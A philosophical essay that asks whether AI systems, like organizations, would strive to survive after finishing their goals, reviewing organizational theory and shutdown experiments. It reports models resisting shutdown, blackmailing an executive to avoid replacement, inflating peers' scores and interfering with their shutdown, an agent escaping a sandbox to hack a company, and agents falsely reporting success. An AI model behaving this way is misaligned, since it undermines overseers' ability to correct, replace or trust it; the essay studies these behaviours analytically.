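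Even if Southan and colleagues are right, the March of Dimes is no better evidence for premise 2. Their argument would show that its change of goal was rationally permissible, but not why anyone made the change or why the leaders thought the foundation should continue. The dispute also matters less after a goal is completed, because neither view gives Marian a reason to press the button once she has painted the wall.

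### Whether the mission was health all along

The best defense of the March of Dimes as an example is that its real mission was always health, and polio was only its first project. On that reading, its leaders kept their final goal and changed only an instrumental one. They also had an ordinary instrumental reason to keep the foundation going, because the work of improving public health is never finished.

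The foundation's original name and stated purpose mentioned only polio, so they don't support this defence. O'Connor's comments in the 1950s about virus research and scientific knowledge do suggest a wider aim, but by then he already had a reason to find one. Better evidence would be a decision by the leaders, before polio was nearly beaten, to give up some polio work because another disease needed the money more. The standard histories of the foundation don't include such a decision.

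The timing of the change fits either reading, because a leader devoted to health might reasonably finish a job that was going well before starting another.

The choice of new causes is more revealing. Glasser looked for neglected problems, as one would expect if the goal were health, but his list of 16 urgent areas included juvenile delinquency, which isn't a disease. The mission would have to have been wider than health, perhaps the welfare of Americans in general, to cover everything the planners considered. A mission that wide could make almost any change look like loyalty to the original purpose. The WCTU could say that it had always stood for moral improvement, and the Townsend Organization could say that its retail sales made old people happier.

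An organization's wider goal therefore has to be identified before the old one is complete, by looking at what the organization did when the two conflicted. By that standard, there is little evidence of a health mission, though O'Connor may have been sincere.

The defence also means that the March of Dimes no longer supports premise 1. If its mission was always health, it never completed that mission and so did not outlive its purpose. It would then have kept going because it still had work to do, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. If the mission was defeating polio, the case does support premise 1, but that mission can't have been the leaders' reason for continuing. The case therefore can't support both premises under a single reading of the goal.

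Even under the wider reading, unfinished work alone did not justify keeping the foundation open. With health as the goal, *q* is close to zero, and the case for staying open depends on *r* − *s*, the difference between what the foundation would achieve and what others would achieve without it. O'Connor was sure the difference was large. Whether he was right depends on where the volunteers, scientists and donations would have gone if he had closed the foundation in 1958. Some would probably have gone to other health charities, including the arthritis foundation that had asked him to wait.

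## Which causes of organizational survival have counterparts in AI systems

Premise 3 holds that AI systems share whatever makes organizations persist. "AI systems" could mean a single model, such as the trained network behind a chatbot, or a group of AI agents, programs that use models to carry out tasks and sometimes divide the work among themselves. It could also mean the company that makes a model, together with the people who use it. A cause of survival can be missing from a model but present in the company that sells it, so it makes sense to look for each of the eight causes in all three.

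### Whether organizations are agents

The comparison would fail if organizations did not really pursue goals. If "the foundation wanted to continue" is only shorthand for what O'Connor wanted, then premise 2 is about people rather than organizations.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in the 2011 book *Group Agency* that some organizations are agents in their own right. List applied the idea to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). By his definition, an agent has something like beliefs about how things are, has something like desires about how they should be, and can act on those desires in light of those beliefs. A firm can meet all three conditions if it keeps sales records, sets a profit target and cuts its prices when sales fall.

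List argues that some organizations are literally agents, because social scientists can't make sense of them otherwise. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations modeled the United States and the Soviet Union the same way during the Cold War. According to List, if we need a property to explain how something behaves, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property, which is also why we believe in gravity. This reasoning doesn't apply to pedestrians on a street or villagers who cooperate on a well, because we can explain what they do one person at a time.

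In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's account with the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals come to share intentions. If coordination among individuals could explain everything a charity does, List's argument would fail at its first step.

Mathematical results cited by List show that a group's view on a question need not follow from its members' views on it, and that in extreme cases no member holds the group's view. Suppose a charity with three trustees has completed its mission. Its rules let it continue only if there is a neglected problem to work on, its staff are suited to the work and donors would pay for it. The trustees vote on each condition separately. Each trustee doubts a different condition, so every condition passes two to one and the charity continues, although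 all three thought it should close.

Nobody in this example wants the charity to continue, and it continues because of how the trustees vote. But the voting procedure doesn't give the charity a goal of maintaining itself either. The same procedure would have closed the charity if one more trustee had doubted that donors would pay.

List then describes group agents as a special case of AI, with people as the hardware instead of electronics. This seems to support premise 3, but he also notes a difference. A group agent is made up of people and can't do anything unless some of them act. People usually only create an AI system, which may need little or no human input once it is running. He compares the makers of an AI system to the parents of an adult, who helped shape their child but don't act through him.

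Unlike a model, an organization has people inside it, and they are most of what keeps it going. This difference matters more for survival than for moral responsibility, which was List's main subject.

### Pay, rules and attachment

A model has no salary, career or pension. The "reward" that developers give a model in training is a number that a training program uses to adjust the model's parameters. The model can't save it, and has no later income to lose when a company withdraws it from service. The company's employees do have salaries, which give them a reason to keep the company open but not much reason to keep any particular model, since their jobs depend on replacing old models with better ones.

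Michels thought that officials became hard to replace because of what they learned on the job. This part of his account might apply to AI systems even though they aren't paid. An agent that has worked on a large project for weeks, and has the only record of what it tried, would also be hard to replace. But its users could copy that record to another agent, which party members could not do with an official's experience.

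Merton's account of rules that turn into ends has a closer counterpart. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system learns a different goal from the one its developers intended because both goals produced the same behaviour in training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with an agent that earned reward for opening chests in a maze and needed a key for each one. The training mazes had more chests than keys, so it was useful to pick up every key. In mazes with more keys than chests, the agent tended to keep collecting keys it could not use.

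The agent in the maze experiment had come to treat keys, which were only a means, as something like an end, even though it had no career to protect or colleagues to please. So training can do to a program roughly what Merton thought bureaucracies do to officials. But Merton's officials became attached to rules and the agent to keys, and neither is an attachment to survival. Training could produce that attachment in the same way only if some attempts kept the agent running and others didn't, and staying in operation went along with reward. This hardly varies when a chatbot learns from single replies. It could vary in training on long tasks with real software, where an agent that accidentally shuts down its own process gets no reward. Whether a model has picked up a self-maintenance goal this way depends on the tasks its developers chose, so the maze experiment can't show whether this has happened.

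Developers can also train against self-preservation. In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry recommends goals that apply only while a system is running and remain subject to further instructions. He would also set the system's reward to zero if it ever resists shutdown. This is a sensible precaution, but goal misgeneralization could affect it too. A model that never faces a real shutdown in training might learn to accept shutdown only in situations that look like tests.

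The loyalty Selznick described grew out of friendships and reputations at work. A model has neither, but it learns from an enormous amount of writing by people who want to live. Boudry uses this to explain a test in which the model Claude, acting as an email agent in a fictional company, threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled its replacement. He thinks the model was continuing a story full of hints and behaved as desperate characters in such stories do.

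If Boudry is right, the model had no settled wish to survive. But people working with an agent may not care whether its blackmail is role-play, and Boudry accepts that such role-play is a good reason not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

Imitation also differs from loyalty to an institution in what the attachment is to. A volunteer who loved the March of Dimes was attached to that organization, while people mostly express attachment to their own lives in their writing. A model imitating that writing would have to apply this attachment to itself somehow. It could apply it to the current conversation, the running program or the stored parameters, each of which ends at a different time.

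### Whether the idea of self-preservation comes from animals

Boudry's larger objection is that people expect AI systems to protect themselves because the only goal-directed agents they used to know were products of natural selection. An animal that fails to stay alive usually fails to reproduce, so animals have evolved a concern with survival that they carry into every situation. A chess program has a goal only in a looser sense, and it doesn't resist when someone switches it off just before checkmate.

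In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that we use the word "goal" for two very different things: the drives of evolved creatures, which hold across contexts and belong to a coherent self, and the targets of digital systems, which are narrow, depend on the context and involve no self.

This is a good objection to anyone who reasons from animals to AI, but it is weaker against Omohundro and Bostrom, whose argument starts from planning rather than biology. A chess engine plans only about pieces on a board, so it can't work out that losing power would make it lose the game. Omohundro and Bostrom's theory concerns agents whose plans also cover things like their power supply. The two sides disagree about how many AI systems will be like that, and most of Boudry's examples are systems with narrower plans.

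Some of Boudry's examples are also quickly becoming outdated. He writes that language models respond only to queries and otherwise sit idle indefinitely, which is truer of chatbots than of agents that work for hours. A reader of his essay pointed to an incident in which an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the reader, the system stole credentials, used many short-lived environments to avoid detection, and kept going over a weekend without human intervention.

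The reader called this functional self-preservation. But an agent may hide simply because being caught would stop it from finishing its task, and nothing in the reader's account suggests that this agent would have tried to keep running once the task was done.

### Contributors, assets and allies

An AI company needs investors and customers, much as a charity needs volunteers and donors. A model needs electricity and computer chips, but it usually has no part in obtaining them. An agent partway through a task needs continued access to its tools, so it has the usual instrumental reason to keep going, but only until the task ends.

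The analogy is stronger for reusable assets. O'Connor's volunteers and scientists could work on diseases other than polio, and a language model used to write software can also translate contracts. Its owner therefore has a good reason to keep it after any one project ends. The model itself has that reason only if it has goals beyond the project. The owner also has less need to keep the model running than O'Connor had to keep his volunteers together, because volunteers drift away when the work stops, whereas a company can store a model's files and start it again later.

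O'Connor and the rest of the polio foundation's board could also choose its next mission. A model usually can't choose its own, because developers control its training and the businesses and people who use it give it instructions. When it finishes one task, someone else normally supplies the next. This is goal succession of a kind, but the model hasn't looked for a new goal in order to survive, as the foundation did. An agent that could change its own instructions or train its successor would be more like a board. Even then, if Bostrom is right, it would have reason to keep its present goal rather than change it to survive longer.

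Outsiders sometimes defend an organization, and they have done the same for an AI model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmth, and some described losing it as losing a friend. After they protested, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1 percent of users were choosing GPT-4o each day.

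GPT-4o's case resembles that of an agency that survives one attempt at abolition because its clients complain, then closes once those clients lose influence. This didn't require GPT-4o to have a goal of preserving itself. Its developers had trained it to be agreeable, and people became fond of it, including some paying customers. A model with such a goal could try to make users fond of it, but the protests aren't evidence that GPT-4o was trying to.

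Many public agencies stay open by legal default, meaning that they continue unless someone acts to close them. The default is mostly the opposite for AI. A model on a company's servers stops answering as soon as the company stops running it, so it is more like a charity that depends on small donations. Published models are an exception, because anyone who has downloaded the files can keep using them and the developer can't recall them. Agents that run on a schedule are another exception, because they may continue until their account runs out of money if nobody remembers to cancel them.

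### Selection by developers and in the wild

Selection has the best claim to work in the same way on organizations and AI systems, because it doesn't depend on what either consists of. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that it will make advanced AI selfish. He relied on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another.
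2. These differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
3. Offspring tend to inherit the differences.

Hendrycks thought AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. There are many systems, some do better than others, and developers copy the features of the ones that do well. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, he expected competition between developers to produce selfish AI.

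Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that a process can meet these minimal conditions without much resembling evolution in nature. Animals inherit traits from one or two parents and change in small steps, whereas AI developers constantly borrow ideas from one another, sometimes replace a whole design, and have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. Boudry and Friederich think a better comparison is domestication, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and often choose the docile ones.

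Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI* between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control.

Selection can make resistance to shutdown rarer or more common, depending on the environment, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 variants of an agent, half accept shutdown and half resist it. Breeders test them in rounds and catch many of those resisting, so each round they keep 90 percent of the accepting variants but only 60 percent of the resistant ones. After five rounds, about 295 accepting variants (500 × 0.9^5) and 39 resistant ones (500 × 0.6^5) remain, and the resistant share has fallen from 50 to 12 percent. If the same 1,000 variants were instead on the open internet, people might try to delete them and succeed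 with 20 percent of the accepting variants in each round but only 5 percent of the resistant ones. After five rounds, about 164 accepting and 387 resistant variants would remain, and the resistant share would have risen to 70 percent.

Breeding can select against resistance only if tests reveal it. Müller and colleagues argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. In the example, suppose that the resistant variants behave perfectly in every test and resist only in situations the testers never thought of. The breeders then keep both kinds at the same rate, so half of the survivors are resistant, the same share as before.

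Boudry answers that dog breeders also worked from outward behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Breeding can work without that knowledge, but dogs don't know when a breeder is assessing them. An AI system that could tell a test from ordinary use would be harder to breed for docility than a dog.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Müller and colleagues that superintelligent systems which reproduced without supervision and competed with one another would be a grave danger, and would resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", and they disagree with Müller and colleagues about how near it is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They say that this copying isn't yet a product of evolution, but that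 it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, but he still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeding and open evolution useful but too vague to base regulation on. They want a measurable way to tell when a deployed system can evolve, and would assess the whole system around a model, not just the model's abilities. This seems right, since a harmless model could become part of an evolving population if the software around it copied agents and kept the successful ones.

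Markets also select among AI systems, and they may not favour determined goal-seekers. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines systems that keep a room at 68 degrees, ranging from an ordinary thermostat to a machine that upgrades your house, buys research and builds a mining empire to do it. In between are what she calls *weak pseudo-agents*, which make an outcome much more likely but don't search for strange new ways to bring it about. Customers might prefer these, as many employers prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. A weak pseudo-agent would be unlikely to discover that its own survival was useful.

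Her critics reply that this works for easy goals, such as driving a car across town. They say that goals nobody has achieved, such as preventing all disease, will require AI systems that find new methods, and that many of those methods will include gathering resources or manipulating people.

### The claim that only survival counts

A broader argument from selection would make most of these distinctions unnecessary. Freestone, in *There is only one goal or drive*, thinks the standard account of AI self-preservation is wrong to treat survival as serving other goals. Anything that fails to perpetuate itself disappears, he says, so survival comes before every other goal, and other goals last only if they help with survival. His example is a bacterium that glows inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The light hides the squid from predators below, and the squid feeds the bacteria. He thinks it would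 be odd to regard the bacteria's survival as a by-product of their glowing.

Freestone admits that his central claim, that whatever lasts is what remains, is a tautology. It is as true of granite, which has no goal, as of bacteria. It also doesn't help much in predicting what any particular system will do while it exists. A rocket stage that burns up after two minutes has done what its designers wanted, so they will build more.

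Eric Drexler points out in *The Resource Frame* that evolution needed an unbroken physical chain of copying, so an organism that didn't maintain itself could not pass anything on. In machine learning, developers select parameters, designs and training methods by how well they perform. They can delete a running copy that performed well and still use its parameters in a thousand new ones, so the copy gains nothing by protecting itself.

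Selection can also produce a desire for something that usually accompanies survival. A reader of Freestone's essay observed that evolution made people want sex, and many now have sex without wanting children. An AI system does the equivalent of reproducing when it satisfies its developers and they give it more computing power and upgrade it. It might therefore come to want to satisfy its developers without caring about the upgrade. Such a system would accept retirement if its developers wanted it to, but it might also deceive them if that satisfied them more.

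### The eight causes compared

| Cause | A single model | A group of AI agents | The company and users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and status | Absent | Absent | Present, but it protects the company more than any model |
| Means that become ends | Uncertain; depends on what training rewarded | Uncertain, for the same reason | Present, as in other organizations |
| Valuing the entity for itself | Uncertain; could come from imitating people | Uncertain | Present in some staff and users |
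| Need for contributors | Weak; access to tools during a task | Weak; access to tools and to one another | Present |
| Reusable assets | A reason for the owner, and for the model only if it has wider goals | The same | Present |
| Clients and allies | Absent | Uncertain; agents can cooperate, but may have no reason to protect one another | Present, as with GPT-4o |
| Continuing by default | Mostly absent, except for published files | Present if the agents run on a schedule | Present in contracts and habits |
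| Selection | Present, but developers can select for accepting shutdown | Uncertain; dangerous if agents copy themselves freely | Present, through competition |

Every cause has an entry in the last column because an AI company is an organization. If OpenAI or Google outlives its purpose, it will be another case like the March of Dimes, and no analogy will be needed. But Premise 3 is meant to be about the AI systems themselves, and none of the causes that depend on people's own interests is clearly present in a single model. The most serious candidates for causes in AI systems are training that turns a means into an end, imitation of human writing, and selection that has escaped human control. Only the maze agent's kind of error resembles anything in the sociology of organizations at all closely, and it can occur without a mission having been completed.

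### Corporations as a counterexample

Grace uses organizations to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. She sets out the usual case that advanced AI would be catastrophic and then rewrites it with corporations in place of AI systems. In outline, her version runs:

1. Any given corporation is likely to pursue goals, because doing so is economically valuable.
2. Its goals are likely to be very bad for people. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that people have, and most goals provide a reason to seek control of everything.
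3. Corporations can do far more than any individual, so a set of them with bad goals would take control of the future.

Few people believe the conclusion. Corporations seek power and cause real harm, but people and other organizations mostly keep them in check. Grace infers that the original argument "proves too much". She expects defenders to answer that corporations consist of people who can restrain them, or aren't clever enough, or aren't coherent enough. She says any of these might be true, but defenders would then have to include the difference in their argument about AI and show that AI systems fall on the dangerous side of it.

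Her critics accept that challenge and reply mainly that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Even a company with 100,000 workers employs only about one in 80,000 people worldwide. It would be more dangerous if its employees worked together perfectly, but they only partly share its aims, and it spends a lot of effort getting them to cooperate. The critics add that economic incentives could also lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but that this would happen, if at all, far more slowly than AI is improving.

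A company that wants to double its staff has to find, hire and train people, who each arrive with their own plans. Someone with enough computer chips can double the number of running copies of an AI model in an afternoon. The copies start with the same training, so they might cooperate better than employees do, and they can also work faster.

AI systems might still find it hard to act together against people, especially in secret. One commentator on the debate compared them to soldiers. Modern weapons make each soldier far more powerful than the 168 Spaniards who began the conquest of the Inca Empire, but no single soldier can take over a country. A coup needs many participants, and attempts often fail because people who are breaking their oaths have little reason to trust each other. The commentator allowed that copies of one model might find it easier to act together because they have so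 much in common.

Another critic thinks Grace chose the wrong organizations, because governments are larger and stronger than corporations and have a worse record. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them, and some have seized great power and brought disaster on millions of people. Corporations might have done similar things if governments had let them. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. The critic concludes that the record of governments neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines the argument about AI.

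The comparison with governments also suggests that corporations look manageable partly because states are stronger than they are. A state can fine a company, break it up or revoke its charter, and would not let one keep nuclear weapons. If corporations are safe partly because states control them, their record is reassuring about AI only while people remain stronger than the AI systems.

Grace's argument is about whether goal-directed systems would overpower people, not whether they would try to survive. A company may fight bankruptcy with every lawyer it can afford and still close because its creditors and the courts were stronger. The closure doesn't show how hard it tried to survive. So corporations could be good evidence that people can contain a system with a self-maintenance goal, without being evidence that such goals are rare.

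A defender of premise 3 has to stress how similar organizations and AI systems are to use organizations as evidence that AI will try to survive, but also how different they are to explain why AI would be harder to contain than Exxon. Both claims could be true if the similarities were in goals and the differences only in capabilities. However, the largest difference is that organizations are made up of people, and this affects both. Employees keep a company going because they need their jobs, but they also limit what it can do by leaking memos, refusing orders and going home at the end of the day.

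## What AI systems do when faced with shutdown or a finished task

Researchers can test the argument's conclusion directly by threatening AI systems with shutdown and recording what they do. Most of these tests use systems that still have work to do, and fewer use systems that have finished a task or never had one.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known tests come from Palisade Research, an AI safety group, where Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems and run a command to request each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

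Telling models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate did not fall to 2 percent until the prompt said that shutdown took priority over everything else. Thorstad concludes that the problem lay largely with one model, and that the results for the other twelve might count as evidence against widespread resistance. This seems generous, because o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 when the prompt didn't tell them to comply.

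In *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) argue that unclear instructions explain the result. Working at Google DeepMind, they built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit all its answers at the end, so a shutdown partway through would leave the task undone. In only 7 percent of 1,000 runs, it went straight on to the command that would shut it down. They counted any other action as non-compliance, including submitting the answers early or saving them, so the other 93 percent were not all sabotage.

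Compliance rose to 84 percent when the researchers warned in the first message that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it. It reached 100 percent when they said clearly that shutdown took precedence over the maths and explained how to comply. The same wording produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini. Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well, even in the Google DeepMind version of the test, so small differences in wording evidently matter.

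Rajamanoharan and Nanda then also told the model that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer one. Compliance stayed at 100 percent. Thorstad cites this trial as evidence that models accept shutdown once they know the reason for it, but the trial can't show that, because the clearer instructions had already removed all the resistance before the model was given a reason.

One of the researchers described the original behaviour as "narrow" instrumental convergence because the model had a task and shutdown would stop it from finishing. A critic replied that the theory had never required more than that. The critic said an agent could work out again in each session that it can't reach its goal if someone turns it off, and could obey a clear instruction only because it currently gives obedience more weight. The researcher answered that people who can set a model's goal in each session can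 also set limits on it, and that a goal the model carried from one session to the next would be more worrying.

They disagree about how dangerous this is, but both think the model was trying to finish its work. The test therefore supports the claim that agents protect themselves while a goal is unfinished, but it does not show what they do once the goal is finished.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) looked more closely at whether models behave this way because it is useful in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven computer jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. Two of the jobs involved a shutdown. In one, the agent had to preserve a training run before a cost control ended it, and in the other it had to submit analyses before its machine went out of service. In both, the shortcut protected the work more than it protected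 the model.

The agents took the shortcut in 5.1 percent of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 1.9 to 17.6 percent. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it in 8.1 percent of runs if it helped with the job and in 0.5 percent if it didn't. Describing higher stakes in the prompt, even existential ones, made almost no difference.

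This fits an instrumental explanation well, since agents rarely took shortcuts that served no purpose, even when they were free to. In 78 of the 83 cases the researchers confirmed from the transcripts, the agent itself connected the shortcut with its task.

The prompt can also give a model a motive to preserve itself. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which self-preserving sabotage dropped to almost nothing when the prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. The DeepMind team noted that businesses almost never use prompts that stress it.

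### Replacement without an assigned goal

The test that Boudry discussed, in which a model used blackmail to avoid replacement, comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). Anthropic ran several versions on 16 models, 100 times each. In one, the model had an assigned goal and the replacement had the opposite goal. In another, the model had no assigned goal, and the emails described the replacement as a better performer with exactly the same priorities. The table gives the share of runs in which each of six models used blackmail.

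| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. The results in the middle column can be explained in the same way as the maths test, because the replacement would have undone the model's work. That explanation doesn't fit the last column, where the replacement was a better system with the same aims. By the formula for the value of continuing, a model that cared only about the company's aims should have stepped aside, yet nine of the 16 models blackmailed someone in at least a quarter of runs.

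The models gave mixed reasons. Some wrote that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted that the replacement shared their priorities, which would again make resisting replacement instrumental. A few simply made statements such as "Self-preservation is critical." Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the setup.

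Some of the behaviour may come from how Anthropic built the scenario. It repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave, and it implied that only blackmail would work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, quotes a critic whose test suggested that the self-preservation depended on one line in the standing instructions about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Even when the model had no assigned goal, its work was not finished and never would be, because it handled email, which keeps arriving.

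*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, includes this experiment and one other under self-preservation and rates the evidence as consistently but weakly positive. The threats in both experiments were so conspicuous that a reader can't distinguish instrumental self-preservation from a simpler reaction to the scenario.

Anthropic claims that its newer models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, no longer blackmail people in these tests, The Jerusalem Post reports. The company had changed its training to stop the behaviour. If the claim is right, developers can remove the behaviour from a known test, but a model could have learned to avoid blackmail without becoming more willing to be replaced.

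In a less dramatic test, described in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should upgrade from one AI system to another that scored slightly higher on average. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed successor. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when cast as that system but replacing it when cast as the successor.

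Thirteen of the 23 models reversed themselves in this way in more than 40 percent of cases. Rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4. In the first role, models often cited switching costs that they dismissed in the second. Six models also judged a version in which the old system was a known security risk, and all six still reversed themselves in at least 30 percent of cases.

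A model might do this because it argues for whichever side it has been given, as a lawyer would. To check, Migliarini and colleagues had models judge the same cases as outsiders. Overall, the outsiders agreed more with the successors, which suggests that the system in use was resisting. But reversals were most common when the two systems' scores were close. In those cases, the outsider version of one model, gpt-oss-20b, mostly agreed with the system in use, so the successor seems to have been the one exaggerating.

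A low rate doesn't always reflect good judgment either. In a test with real systems' scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with worse results.

Describing the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old system (the same model with further training) reduced the reversals by 8.7 percentage points in one Qwen model and 16.5 in another. This roughly fits Bostrom's account if the models expected a fine-tuned version to keep their goals. But nobody had told them the successor's goals, and they may have judged that an upgrade within the same family would be easier to install.

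### Models that protect other models

An organization's allies can keep it going even if its own staff have given up. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behavior in AI systems. They gave eight models jobs that would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent, for example because its work had failed a test. The prompts did not stress the importance of completing a goal. All eight models sometimes protected the other agent, through actions such as inflating its scores or interfering with its shutdown. They did so more often if records showed that it had been a cooperative partner. Fortune reports that the highest rate was 99.7 percent, for Gemini 3 Flash protecting such a partner.

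*Peer-preservation in LLMs*, a later replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter's team could not reproduce its own published figures when it repeated the test on that model.

The replicators also replaced the AI partner with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected people about as much as they protected other AI systems. This suggests that they were reluctant to harm a colleague, and makes loyalty to other machines an unlikely explanation. A group of agents that behaved this way could still be hard to shut down, even if none of them had a self-maintenance goal.

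The replicators connect their work with the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents took unauthorized actions to help one another. But in August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

### Shutdown after the work is done

Rajamanoharan and Nanda also ran what appears to be the closest thing to a test of how AI systems behave after finishing their task. They returned to their original, unclear instructions but let the model submit all its answers before telling it to shut down. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 of theirs. When told to shut down mid-task under the same instructions, Gemini had complied immediately only 7 percent of the time.

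When something never happens in *n* trials, its true rate is probably below about 3/*n*. So the true rate of resistance after completion was probably below 0.3 percent for Gemini and 0.6 percent for each of the other two, at least in this setting. An agent that cared only about the maths would behave this way, since it had nothing left to gain by staying on.

A model that slightly preferred to continue, but put instructions first, would have produced the same 1,000 compliant runs, because shutting down was the only instruction it had left after submitting its answers. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that their results leave room for such a mild preference.

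Nobody with authority over the foundation ordered O'Connor to close it, and he had years to plan. The models had no warning, no staff and nothing obvious to do next. A charity that closes when its founder tells it to would be a better comparison.

### Agents that invent work, and agents that stop too soon

An organization that outlives its purpose usually finds something else to do. In *AutoBuddy* (2026), always-on agents in a simulated workplace had to find and carry out tasks on their own. Over 51 runs, they raised 1,663 tasks that matched nothing on the researchers' list. They also brought up 2,304 items that were already closed and treated 43 percent of them as still open.

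The agents had been assigned to find work, and doing unnecessary tasks did not lower their scores on the necessary ones, which may explain why they resembled a bureau making work for itself. No one threatened to switch them off if they ran out of tasks. A conscientious human assistant might also mistake a closed request for an open one, which is an error about whether the job is done.

Unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, coding agents often become sure too easily that they have finished. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents that build on their own code over many steps, found that failing agents rarely ran out of time. They stopped early and reported success, typically once the tests they could see had passed. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a page-layout program that passed every visible test but still sized some elements incorrectly. Two visible tests covered those elements,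 compared with 22 hidden ones.

When an agent keeps going, the reason may lie outside the model. People usually run agents through a harness, a program that passes messages and tools to the model. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compares agents under two conditions. In the first, the run ends when the agent stops. In the second, the instructions tell the agent not to leave the work unfinished, and the harness sends it back to work up to six times if it stops early. An observer who saw only the second agent might think it was determined to continue, when the people who wrote the harness had set it up to do so.

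*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) includes a case closer to mission completion, in which some coding agents receive a report of a defect that no longer exists and should say so. The study distinguishes giving up too early from *over-persistence*, or continuing after the evidence shows that the agent needs outside help. A version of the defect test that also told the agents they would be shut down would come close to the missing experiment.

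### Rival explanations of resistance

Trying to finish the task accounts for much of the resistance in the maths test and for the effect of usefulness in *Instrumental Choices*. It doesn't account for blackmail by models that had a capable successor and no assigned goal.

Some models may have treated the shutdown message as part of a puzzle. In a third of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply immediately, its written reasoning included the question of whether the message was part of the real challenge. Gemini failed less often after an advance warning, but the question appeared in 89 percent of those failures. One of the Google DeepMind researchers compared the model to someone in an escape room who hears that taking the next key will end the game early. That person might well assume that the point was to get around the announcement.

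Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it said it was being tested. Anthropic asked the model to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it called the situation real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it called it an evaluation. This is some evidence against the view that the blackmail was only a performance for the testers. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour, and a model playing a role may say the situation is real as part of that role.

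Anthropic now favours imitation as the explanation for the blackmail. In a statement quoted by the news site Parameter, the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. That is plausible, but it is the developer's account of its own product, and it doesn't settle whether the model was briefly imitating a character or had learned a lasting goal from that text.

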